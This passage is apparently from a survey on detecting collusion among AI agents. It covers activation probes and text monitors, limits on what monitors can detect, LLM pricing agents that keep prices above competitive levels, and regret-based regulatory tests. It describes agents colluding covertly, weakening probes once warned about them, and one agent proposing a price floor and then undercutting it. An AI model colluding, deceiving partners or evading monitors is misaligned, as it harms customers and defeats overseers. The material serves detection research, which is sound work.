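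Finding the instruction would explain the bids without any agreement between the agents, but it would not clear the firms, because their managers may have agreed that both firms would use it. To settle that question, an investigator would need the firms' correspondence as well as the system prompts and stored contexts of both agents.

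## Collusion monitors with and without access to model activations

The tests on the two bidders require control of at least one of them. A company that serves the model can also search its activations for signs of collusion while the agents work. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, so comparing monitors that use activations with monitors that read only text should indicate how much outsiders lose. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) built NARCBench, a benchmark for this comparison that first appeared in April 2026. They report almost perfect detection from activations, but later work suggests that much of that success comes from detecting the agents' instructions.

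### Colluding and honest runs

The main part of NARCBench has 50 scenarios from 17 fields, in which four agents discuss a choice between two options and then vote. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides which of two patients receives a liver. The clinical evidence slightly favours a teacher over a retired executive. In the colluding version, a system prompt tells two agents that the hospital's largest benefactor wants the executive to get the liver, and instructs them to argue for him on medical grounds without mentioning the benefactor. The two confer on a private channel before the public discussion. In the honest version, all four have ordinary instructions.

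Rose and colleagues ran every scenario in both versions. They kept the 36 colluding runs in which both colluders voted for their assigned option and their messages showed signs of coordination.

Two further parts test whether a monitor trained on these committees works in other settings. The *transfer* part has 72 runs, half of them honest, across six other kinds of task. In one, a developer submits code with a deliberate security flaw and an accomplice reviews it leniently. The *blackjack* part has 20 honest runs and 20 colluding runs, in which two of the four players share information about the cards through a signal hidden in ordinary table talk.

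### From agent scores to a group score

The monitor is an activation probe trained to separate colluders from honest agents in the committee runs. Training produces a direction d in the space of activations, and an agent's score is the position of its own standardised activations z along that direction:

sᵢ = zᵢ · d

A higher score means that the agent's activations look more like those of the colluders in training.

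The monitor must then turn four scores into one, without knowing which agents might be colluding. Rose and colleagues compare five rules. *Peak suspicion* takes the highest score. *Deception split* assumes that two of the four agents are colluding, and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest:

S = (s₍₁₎ + s₍₂₎)/2 − (s₍₃₎ + s₍₄₎)/2

The rules can rank groups differently by how suspicious they are. A group with scores of 3, 0, 0 and 0 has a peak of 3 and a split of 1.5, while a group with scores of 2, 2, 0 and 0 has a peak of 2 and a split of 2. The split doesn't change when something raises all four scores equally. This prevents false alarms from some shared causes, such as a shared prompt, but the split would also miss a group in which every member colluded.

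Two other rules each train a second classifier, one on summaries of the four scores and the other on all four agents' activations. *Activation alignment* measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores. Rose and colleagues argue from statistical theory that no rule is known to be best for every group size and strength of signal, and in their results the best rule varies by model and task.

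### Probes against text monitors

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With the best rule for each of four open-weight models, AUROC was 1.00 on the committees and at least 0.99 on blackjack. On the transfer tasks, it was 0.93 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.88 for Qwen3-32B, 0.86 for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.72 for GPT-OSS-20B.

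The best rule's score overstates how well the method would work in practice, because someone deploying the monitor would have to choose a rule in advance. For GPT-OSS-20B on blackjack, the five rules' scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. When Rose and colleagues put two colluders among eight agents instead of four, the best score for Qwen3-32B on the transfer tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

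With its alarm threshold set to allow 1 per cent false alarms, the best rule caught 38 per cent of colluding runs on the transfer tasks. That figure is imprecise because there were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would mean a false alarm rate of 2.8 per cent.

Text monitors did much worse on blackjack. Claude models that read the conversation could not separate colluding runs from honest ones unless they had seen examples of the kind of signal involved. When Claude Sonnet received examples from the data used to train the probes, it caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs. With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is about 34 to 74 per cent. Rose and colleagues designed the blackjack task to defeat monitors that read the transcript, so the results are weak evidence of how those monitors would perform on ordinary collusion.

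### Collusion without an instruction

The colluders in NARCBench follow an order to collude. To study collusion that nobody requests, Rose and colleagues used a set-up by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents check each other's work over ten rounds. A software fault limits the length of their messages, so neither can send enough for the other to verify. Rose and colleagues count it as collusion when an agent approves the work anyway, which happened in 229 of 480 rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' justifications for their verdicts and their later reflections, and found that they stated the coordination in only 2 of the 229 rounds.

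The probes trained on committees also did poorly here. The best of the five rules reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three were no better than guessing.

The figure of 2 in 229 is weaker evidence against text monitors than it appears. Rose and colleagues say that the agents may simply have shown poor judgement, in which case there was no coordination for them to mention. The count also covers only the justifications and reflections. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested monitors on episodes released by Shi, Zhang and Yang. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel, while Mohsin and Rahman's own probe scored 0.50. A text monitor's performance therefore depends heavily on which of the agents' messages it can read.

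### Agents that refuse to collude

Mohsin and Rahman wrote their paper mainly to question the high scores on NARCBench. Every colluder in that benchmark had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it.

They rebuilt the committee task with Qwen3-14B, using groups of three to eight agents and any number of colluders smaller than the whole group. They also added *decliners*, agents that receive the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence saying that they have decided not to go along. The decliners refused in 681 of their 706 private replies.

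A probe trained the same way as NARCBench's did not distinguish colluders from decliners (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also reconstructed AcMAS, a detector by Xu and colleagues that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. Their reconstruction flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of decliners.

A new probe, trained with decliners included among the honest examples, separated the two groups perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman then deleted the instruction and the private messages from each agent's context and ran the model over the same public messages again. AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61, so the probe had relied mostly on the deleted text. Some of the drop may have occurred because the probe had never seen inputs of this kind in training. But the probe also flagged 59 per cent of the episodes in which the colluders received the instruction and did not act on it.

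An outsider with an open model's weights and the agents' public messages, but not their private prompts, could compute much the same activations as those in the deletion test. The test therefore suggests that the weights would not help an outsider much without those prompts.

### Outcomes and public arguments

Mohsin and Rahman call the problem with instructions one of three pitfalls. Another is outcome leakage, which arises when a monitor scores an episode after the vote. If colluding episodes count only when every colluder votes for the target option, the votes reveal the collusion. A rule that flagged any episode with a vote for the target reached an AUROC of 0.990, but before the vote it had no votes to check. For language models that read the conversation, AUROC was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

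Rose and colleagues are inconsistent about when NARCBench scores its committees. In one passage, they take the committee activations from the three discussion rounds, and in another, from the final vote. In either case, every colluding committee run they kept includes both colluders' votes for the target. The transfer tasks are less selective, since an attempt counts as collusion even if the honest agents spot the planted flaw.

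The remaining pitfall is in comparing probes with text monitors. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote, which left a text monitor with little to find. To estimate how much anyone could learn from public arguments, Mohsin and Rahman labelled each message with the option it supported, and a classifier they trained on those labels caught 5 per cent of attempts.

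The paper describes this classifier as an upper bound on text monitors, but some of the paper's own text monitors beat it, presumably because an agent's wording is stronger evidence of collusion than the position it takes. The table shows results before the vote, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, for 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 episodes without any.

| Monitor | Attempts caught | AUROC |
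|---|---|---|
| Classifier using each agent's public position | 5% | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 18% | 0.72 |
| Word-count classifier | 20% | 0.68 |
| Language model reading the conversation (Mistral-Small-24B) | 25% | 0.67 |
| Probe trained like NARCBench's | 6% | 0.78 |
| Probe trained with decliners as honest examples | 86% | 0.99 |
| Probe trained on agents' own decisions | 45% | 0.91 |

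The probe trained like NARCBench's has a higher AUROC than any of the text monitors but catches fewer collusion attempts than most of them. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, and few operators could tolerate the false alarms that most of those thresholds produce.

### Detecting a decision or a trained goal

The probe in the last row of the table comes from a different experiment. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents one prompt that invited them to collude but left the choice to them, then trained a probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. Both groups saw the same instruction, so the probe could not use it to tell them apart. Its AUROC was 0.93, or 0.73 after the instruction and private messages were deleted, so the decision does leave some trace in the activations.

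This *decision probe* is still a weak alarm. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught 19 per cent of attempts, and 45 per cent after Mohsin and Rahman added several kinds of honest episodes to its training data. They chose those additions while exploring the data, so the higher figure needs confirmation. Adding more examples of agents that joined did not help. The probe's worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons.

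They also tested a collusive goal that appears in no prompt. They registered the design, analysis and criterion for success in advance, then trained two sets of small adjustments to the model's weights. They trained one set on replies from agents that had colluded, with the instruction to collude removed, and the other, a control, on replies from honest coordinators. On ten new scenarios, every agent had the same honest prompt and only the weights differed. In a pilot, agents with the collusive adjustments voted for the target 96 per cent of the time, and the controls never did.

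The probe trained with decliners distinguished colluders from agents that had the honest adjustments with an AUROC of 0.995, and the decision probe did so with an AUROC of 0.93. Both met the registered criterion. On messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public, they still reached 0.99 and 0.89, so they were detecting something that the public conversation did not yet show.

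The alarm thresholds worked less well. At its threshold from the earlier experiments, the probe trained with decliners flagged every colluding run, but also 21 per cent of runs with the honest adjustments and 28 per cent of runs with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14 per cent of colluding runs. Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that the probes may have detected some stylistic trace of the colluders' replies instead of a goal, and note that the agents learned something closer to joint sabotage than to collusion with a motive.

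### What access to activations adds

Access to activations clearly helps monitors detect collusion. In the committee experiment, the best probe caught 86 per cent of attempts, compared with 25 per cent for the best text monitor. But most of this advantage came from private instructions that the text monitors were not allowed to read. A provider that logs its customers' prompts could look for such instructions directly. A probe is more useful when the people monitoring the agents don't have the instructions, for example because an attacker slipped them into an agent's input, or when the goal of colluding comes from training.

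NARCBench's results do not show that access to activations solves detection. No monitor in these studies reliably distinguishes an agent that chooses to collude from one that was only instructed to, and none has worked well on collusion that arises without instructions. Warning the agents also weakens the probes. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents about the monitor, the share of attempts caught fell from 87 to 71 per cent, and when they also told the colluders to evade it, the share fell to 55 per cent. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

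### Markets with models from several organisations

The monitor proposed for Ghanem's procurement market, where the bidding agents belong to competing firms, uses only the trace (messages, tool calls and timing). It checks whether an agent's output predicts who wins across repeated runs, and whether the pattern disappears when the agents' identities are shuffled. It combines this evidence with unusual wording, timing and tool use, and sets its alarm threshold using runs known to be honest.

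Nobody yet knows how much collusion such a monitor would catch. Ghanem submitted the paper in August 2026 with invented detection rates, clearly labelled as placeholders for later measurements. What he does offer is a mathematical limit. Let P₀ be the distribution of traces that honest agents produce and P₁ the distribution under collusion. For a monitor with false-alarm rate α, the share of colluding runs it detects, TPR, satisfies

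TPR ≤ α + TV(P₀, P₁) ≤ α + √(ε/2), where ε = D(P₀ ‖ P₁)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. An alarm is an event, so collusion cannot raise its probability by more than TV. D is relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The second inequality is Pinsker's.

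A monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate only to the extent that collusion changes the trace. If the trace is the same with and without collusion, ε is zero and the monitor does no better than guessing. An observer faces this problem when trying to tell whether the two bidders that never go below 10 agreed on that limit or were instructed to follow it. Giving the monitor access to activations as well can increase ε but never reduce it.

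Suppose ε is 0.005 for a single round. A monitor with a 1 per cent false alarm rate could then detect at most 6 per cent of collusion from that round alone. But if the rounds are independent, their values of ε add up. The limit rises to 51 per cent after 100 rounds and reaches 100 per cent after about 400. Ghanem's claim that collusion below some rate is undetectable therefore depends on how many rounds the monitor can observe.

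If a monitor sees only a fraction ρ of the colluders' messages, and those messages are independent, the limit on its detection rate becomes α + √(ρε/2), where α is the false-alarm rate. Seeing a quarter of the messages instead of all of them halves the margin above α.

The limit applies to any monitor that works from the trace, but the proposed detector depends on further assumptions. The monitor must understand the task and have honest runs for comparison, which an outside observer would struggle to get in a real market. The colluders may know how the detector works, but they must not know which honest runs set its threshold, and they must be able to change their methods only through prompts, not by retraining a model.

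One of Ghanem's conclusions also conflicts with his definitions. He argues that giving agents tools lowers the communication rate above which collusion becomes detectable, and that this makes detection harder. But a lower threshold would make more collusion detectable. If tools give colluders more places to hide information, the threshold should rise.

### Auctions with identical and mixed models

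*Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which bidding agents can pass internal model states directly to each other, without writing any text, and the platform can inspect those states. The monitor learns what harmless exchanges look like, then looks for unusual states that change the receiver's bids relative to a matched run in which the state was blocked or replaced with a harmless one.

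Averaged over four model families, the monitor's AUROC was 0.993 when both agents ran on the same family and 0.854 when they ran on different ones. The monitor could inspect the private states in both cases, so lack of access does not explain the drop. Models from different families encode information differently, and the system has to translate between their representations.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The hidden collusion used one fixed signal prepared in advance, and the receiver was prompted to expect a private message and work out its intent. The colluding runs also include some in which the agents colluded in public text, so the figures don't measure how well the monitor detects hidden collusion alone. For identical models, the monitor had an average AUROC of 0.758 using only unusual states and 0.814 using only the effect on bids. Much of its success therefore seems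 to depend on the matched run, which a platform can produce only if it can rerun the agents.

Kaur and colleagues also consider a platform with full access to some agents and control over only the prompts of others, but they use this mixed access to correct bids, not to detect collusion. Raising the share of agents with full access from a quarter to three-quarters increased their measure of how far bids returned to normal by 58.3 percentage points. Full access to every agent fully restored normal bidding, but only because the correction replays the matched honest run.

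### How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent does not mean that 99 per cent of alarms are real. The share that are real also depends on how common collusion is. If a fraction π of runs involve collusion, that share is

P(collusion | alarm) = TPR · π / [TPR · π + α(1 − π)]

Suppose an operator monitors 100,000 runs and 100 of them involve collusion. The decision probe catches 45 per cent of collusion attempts and falsely flags 1 per cent of honest runs, so it would flag 45 colluding runs and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 45 of the 1,044 alarms, or 4.3 per cent, would be real.

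The next table repeats the calculation for other monitors that Mohsin and Rahman tested and for two rates of collusion.

| Monitor | Caught | False alarms | Real alarms if 1 run in 1,000 colludes | Real alarms if 1 in 100 colludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best text monitor | 25% | 1% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Decision probe | 45% | 1% | 4.3% | 31% |
| Decision probe, stricter threshold | 24% | 0.1% | 19% | 71% |
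| Probe trained with decliners | 86% | 1% | 7.9% | 46% |
| Probe trained with decliners, stricter threshold | 70% | 0.1% | 41% | 88% |

When collusion is rare, reducing false alarms matters more than catching a larger share of cases. The stricter threshold nearly halves the number of cases the decision probe catches, but makes each alarm more than four times as likely to be real.

False-alarm rates can also rise when a monitor is applied to a new kind of task. When Mohsin and Rahman applied a probe trained on code review to committees without resetting its threshold, false alarms rose from 1 to 4 per cent. If agents colluded in one run in 1,000, only 2.4 per cent of alarms would be real at that higher rate, even if the monitor caught every case.

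Each alarm from the decision probe multiplies the odds of collusion by 0.45/0.01, or 45. If the odds start at 1 to 999, one alarm raises them to about 1 to 22, and a second, independent alarm would raise them to about 2 to 1. But repeated alarms about the same group are unlikely to be independent, because agents that coordinate privately for honest reasons could set off the probe every time they meet.

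## Pricing agents judged from market data

The monitors in the committee and auction studies read what agents write or compute. A competition authority often has to decide whether sellers are colluding from prices and sales alone. Economists study this problem in simulated markets, where they control whether the agents can talk to each other.

### A market with two sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents in charge of competing products for 300 periods. Each period, the agents set prices at the same time, then learned both prices and their own sales and profit. They could not exchange messages. Each agent wrote plans and insights that its program copied into its next prompt. The prompt's stated goal was the highest long-run profit, but it did not describe how demand worked or mention that the competitor was a program.

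Sales follow a standard model of demand in which the cheaper product sells more but never takes the whole market. With prices measured in units of production cost, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 100 · exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing.

Fish and colleagues compare the agents' prices with two benchmarks. At the *competitive price* of 1.47, each seller earns 22.29, and neither could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. The *monopoly price* of 1.92 maximizes the sellers' combined profit, and each earns 33.75. But a seller that cut its price to 1.65 while its rival stayed at 1.92 would earn about 41 and leave the rival with about 20. Two sellers that both keep to the monopoly price therefore each give up an immediate gain in every period.

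The main experiment used GPT-4 (version 0613) in December 2023 and January 2024, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. GPT-4 was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. The prompts differ by a few phrases. P1 tells the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability", while P2 adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

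Both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. P2 agents averaged 1.69, about halfway to the monopoly price. P1 agents charged significantly more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits. A shopkeeper could innocently write either prompt. Fish and colleagues later changed P2 to tell agents that earlier profit is preferable to later profit. In theory, this should make undercutting more attractive, but the average price barely changed.

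### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues found that agents tended to follow each other's price changes, which they interpreted as a system of rewards and punishments. In P1 runs, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower in one period, the agent's own price was about 1 cent lower in the next. In P2 runs, the response was about a fifth as large.

Responses this mild would not deter a rival from cutting its price. If the same pattern held for larger cuts and an agent permanently lowered its price from 1.92 to 1.65, its rival would settle at about 1.87, and the agent would earn about 39 per period instead of 33.75. The agents' written plans matter because the agents may have expected a harsher reaction than this.

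Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted finished runs from an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and erased its insights. Over 3,024 restarts, the next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting, inserted the same way, lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the insights cannot explain both results, so the content of the plan matters. The increase is only about 9 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so avoiding price wars is probably a small part of the explanation.

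### Newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment on GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Average profit was 27.19, about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. After two years of model development, the tendency to price above the competitive level was still present, but weaker than in GPT-4 under the same prompt.

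Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found large differences between developers. He gave a shortened version of P1 to four sellers in a market with the same kind of demand, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. He used the cheapest model from each of four providers in September 2026, with reasoning at its lowest setting, and ran 20 markets of 200 periods for each combination of models. The table shows markets in which all four sellers used the same model. The profit column is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers captured.

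| Model | Average first price | Average final price | Profit captured | Runs far above the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 1.91 | 79% | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 2.29 | 72% | 4 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 1.51 | 24% | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 | 2.62 | −15% | 14 of 20 |

GPT-5 nano reversed the earlier result for OpenAI's models, but its sellers drifted to prices so high that many customers bought nothing, rather than competing. A regulator looking only at profits would have mistaken these markets for competitive ones. Lee used a smaller model, less reasoning and more sellers than Fish and colleagues, so the two studies don't show that OpenAI's models became less collusive over time.

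Lee also tested markets that mixed models. Those with two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92 per cent of the gap in profit, while those with one seller of each model captured 2 per cent. Overall, mixed markets did not differ significantly from unmixed ones. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied markets in which pairs of firms choose quantities instead of prices and, according to Lee's summary, found that pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs running the same model. Sellers can therefore sustain high prices even when they run different models. Lee collected his data on two days and could not rule out that a provider had updated its model between them.

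### Agreements between vending machines

Agents that can communicate with each other sometimes agree on prices. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, runs Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents operate competing vending machines at one location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there.

In a later test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the agents were paying $1.50 for each drink when Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

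Models differ in how readily they propose price collusion. Andon Labs' first-hand report *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* says that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena contest with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes reasoning in which Opus 4.8 rejected a plan to raise prices with a competitor as "risky and probably against the rules". These reports describe selected episodes, so they show that agents can make price agreements but not how often they do.

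### High prices without an agreement

Sol's agreement is clear from the emails, but an observer who saw only the prices, with two machines at $2.15 and one at $2.14, might have concluded that a seller had undercut its rivals in ordinary competition.

Lee's markets show that high prices can also arise without any agreement. Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude sellers opened at exactly 2.50 in all 220 of theirs. They chose these prices before seeing any rival's price, so the match must come from the shared model and prompt. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half what it would have earned under competition.

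High prices can also persist because sellers stop reacting. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in only 22 per cent of cases and Claude sellers in 18 per cent. Such infrequent responses are hard to reconcile with a cartel that punishes members for undercutting.

The agents' own descriptions don't show whether they coordinated. About half of the all-DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price and most of the rest ended well above it, but the agents described both outcomes as tacit collusion. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design. That definition is useful for measuring harm to customers, but it includes prices that result from shared habits or inertia as well as from coordination.

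An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by replaying recorded prices to a seller, similar to the replayed feedback suggested for the guessing game. A regulator can't run that experiment on a real market, so it needs a test that works on records of what the sellers did.

### Calibrated regret

American courts generally require evidence of an express agreement before they find sellers guilty of collusion. Sellers who keep prices high only by watching each other engage in *tacit collusion*, which is not unlawful in itself. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a standard for pricing algorithms under which a seller is not colluding if its prices are close to the most profitable response to the market it faces, including its rivals' current prices. A seller in a cartel fails this standard because it could earn more by undercutting the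 others. The standard does not require evidence of communication or inspection of the algorithm.

They measure the shortfall by *calibrated regret*, the average profit per round that a seller forgoes by not replacing each price it used with a better one:

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) · xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) · xₜ(pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the seller's price in round t, c is its unit cost, and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would have sold in that round at price p if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. The rule σ replaces each price with another or leaves it unchanged.

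Suppose a seller with no production costs can charge 8 or 10, and always charges 10. It sells half a unit per round on average and earns 5. At 8 it would have sold three-quarters of a unit and earned 6, so its calibrated regret is 1 per round.

A more common measure, *best-in-hindsight regret*, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price throughout. Hartline and colleagues reject it because it can fail to detect collusion by a seller with private information. Suppose the market above describes busy days, and half of all days are quiet. On quiet days, the seller charges 4 and earns 3, and nobody would buy at 8 or 10. Its average profit is (5 + 3)/2 = 4. Charging 8 every day would earn (6 + 0)/2 = 3. If charging 4 on busy days earned 4, charging it every day would earn 3.5. No single price would earn more than the seller's actual profit, so its best-in-hindsight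 regret is not positive. Its calibrated regret is 0.5, because it could have earned 4.5 by replacing 10 with 8 and keeping 4.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, can fail even without private information. In its example, one seller uses an algorithm that minimises this regret, and another seller manipulates it into charging high prices for a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, yet the regret of both shrinks to zero over time.

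Under calibrated regret, sellers' prices can also move together for legitimate reasons. If every hotel in a business district raises its prices during the week because demand is higher, each may be making its best response to the same information.

### Unknown costs and unseen sales

A regulator seldom knows a seller's costs. *Plausible regret* is the lowest calibrated regret for any cost within a range that the regulator considers possible:

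R* = min over c of R(c)

In the example with prices of 8 and 10, a seller with cost c gains 1 − 0.25c per round by lowering its price. The gain is smaller at higher costs because the seller profits less from extra sales. Plausible regret is 0.5 if the regulator allows costs from 0 to 2, but falls to zero if it allows costs up to 4, which makes the seller look competitive.

The regulator also does not know what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The 2024 test therefore requires the algorithm to choose prices partly at random. For each round, the seller must record the probability of every possible price, the price it posted and the quantity it sold. The regulator estimates sales at a price p by

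x̃ₜ(p) = xₜ(p)/πₜ(p) if the seller posted p, and 0 otherwise

where πₜ(p) is the probability of posting p. If the seller charges 8 at random in a tenth of rounds and sells 0.75 each time, each of those rounds counts as 7.5 and every other round as zero, which averages to the correct 0.75.

A language-model agent usually outputs one price without giving the probability that it would have chosen any other. Hartline and colleagues describe a wrapper program that replaces the algorithm's price with a random one in a small share of rounds. The operator would then know the exact probability of posting each price, given the model's output, so even a firm that reaches its model through an API could keep the required records.

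Some sellers never want to charge certain prices, and the 2025 paper changes the test to accommodate them. It uses *pessimistic regret*, the highest calibrated regret consistent with the observed data. The following example assumes that demand never rises with price, each round offers at most one unit, and production costs nothing. If a seller has only ever charged 10 and sold half a unit, it could have sold anywhere from half a unit to a full unit at 8. It might therefore have earned as much as 8 instead of 5, so its pessimistic regret is 3. But if the seller has occasionally charged 7 under the same conditions and sold 0.6 units, it could have sold at most 0.6 units at 8 and earned at most 4.8. That is less than the 5 it earned at 10, so the data rule out a gain from charging 8 even though the seller never tried that price.

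### How much data the test needs

A seller passes the 2024 test if its estimated plausible regret plus a margin of error is no more than twice a target that the regulator sets. Hartline and colleagues prove that the following number of rounds is enough:

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) · (k · p_max/ε)² · (1/π_min + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest possible price, α is the permitted chance of error, ε is the margin of error, and π_min is the lowest probability with which the seller ever posts any price.

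The formula gives about 490,000 rounds for two possible prices, a top price of 1, a margin of 0.1, a 5 per cent chance of error and a probability of at least 10 per cent for each price. For ten prices, each posted with a probability of at least 1 per cent, it gives about 1.7 billion. The formula guarantees accuracy in the worst case, so fewer rounds may be enough in practice. A large online shop that treats each visitor as a round could plausibly collect hundreds of thousands of rounds, but a firm that changes its prices once a day could not.

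Pricing more randomly reduces the data needed but costs the seller money. When the top price is 1, the wrapper can raise a seller's regret by up to k · π_min per round. With two prices, each charged at least 10 per cent of the time, that is up to 0.2, twice the margin of error in the example.

### What a pass or a fail shows

A seller that passes the test has shown that its prices were close to the best response to its market, for at least one cost the regulator considers possible, but it may still have an agreement with other sellers. Sellers could agree to price as though their costs were higher, or to ignore information that would lead them to charge less, and Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the test would miss both. A seller that joins a cartel and immediately undercuts it, as Sol did, may also pass.

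Plausible regret depends heavily on the range of costs the regulator permits. In Lee's market, four sellers with true costs of 1 that all charged the monopoly price would have zero plausible regret if the regulator allowed costs of about 1.75. The same weakness appears in the 2025 paper's simulations of Q-learning, an older kind of learning algorithm. Sellers that had settled on high prices showed high regret when the regulator used a narrow, accurate range of costs, but low regret when the range extended far above the true cost.

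A seller that fails the test has either missed profitable price changes or kept too little data to show that it didn't, and neither proves an agreement. By Lee's demand formula, each Gemini seller stuck at 3.00 earned about 0.03 per round and could have earned 0.54 by charging 1.80, so its regret was about 0.51. In a perfect cartel at the monopoly price, each seller's regret would be only about 0.15. Under the test, a shared habit of bad pricing would therefore count as a worse failure than a successful cartel.

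The test would also fail sellers that keep prices high because they fear a price war, as some of the GPT-4 agents seem to have done. Their caution might be good business if rivals really would retaliate, but calibrated regret doesn't account for retaliation because it holds rivals' prices fixed in each round. The main legal difficulty is that the test in effect requires algorithms to ignore how rivals will react. In a 1988 decision that Hartline and colleagues quote, Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

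### The case for a per se rule

Hartline and colleagues argue that regulators could require every pricing algorithm to pass a test. This would be a *per se rule*, which prohibits conduct without examining its effects in each case. The alternative in American law is the *rule of reason*, under which a court weighs a practice's purpose and effects.

They accept that an algorithm may fail the test without colluding, but consider the requirement fair because sellers can meet it. Known algorithms reduce calibrated regret towards zero whatever rivals do, and the wrapper lets other good algorithms produce the necessary records at a small cost. A seller that fails could therefore pass by switching algorithms, even if its rivals don't cooperate. The rule would also be narrower than San Francisco's ban on automated rent-setting, which excludes even algorithms that promote competition.

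For a language model behind an API, the test is more practical than inspecting the algorithm because it uses records from actual sales and needs nothing from the model's provider. Source code would show little about how a neural network sets prices, and a seller could design an algorithm to behave well only during a regulator's trial runs. The test's result applies only to the period the sales records cover, so a pass would be weak evidence about the next version of the model.

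One serious objection to a universal rule is that many small sellers could not collect enough data to pass. Another is that costs are unknown. The 2025 paper concludes that regulators may have to investigate which costs are reasonable in a particular market, which brings back part of the case-by-case inquiry that a per se rule is meant to avoid. The rule seems most workable for large platforms with many transactions and well-documented costs. Even there, it would only identify prices that are hard to justify as competition, and an authority would still need the sellers' messages to prove an agreement.

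## Moltbook and agent accounts whose operators are hidden

Anyone can read the messages on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, but outsiders can't tell who or what wrote them. As on Reddit, agents post, comment and vote in topic communities, which Moltbook calls *submolts*. People are only supposed to watch. The site became famous within days for posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and the end of humanity. Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook, which by then claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*.

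The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own machines and connect to a language model. An agent joins by loading a file of instructions from Moltbook, including one to check the site at regular intervals. At each check, called a *heartbeat*, the agent reads the feed and decides whether to post or comment.

Researchers have studied Moltbook from the outside. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) used the site's public interface to collect the first twelve days of activity. The data included each post's text, author name, time, submolt and vote total, but not the identities of the voters. The interface returned at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments. It did not identify the model, prompt or person behind any account. Profiles help little, since *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026)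 found that only 1.5 per cent of agents name a model in theirs.

Price and colleagues conclude that public traces cannot show whether a person, an agent or a simple script operated an account. Other researchers assumed an answer, as when *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no human users take part in the interactions.

### A timing signal for human steering

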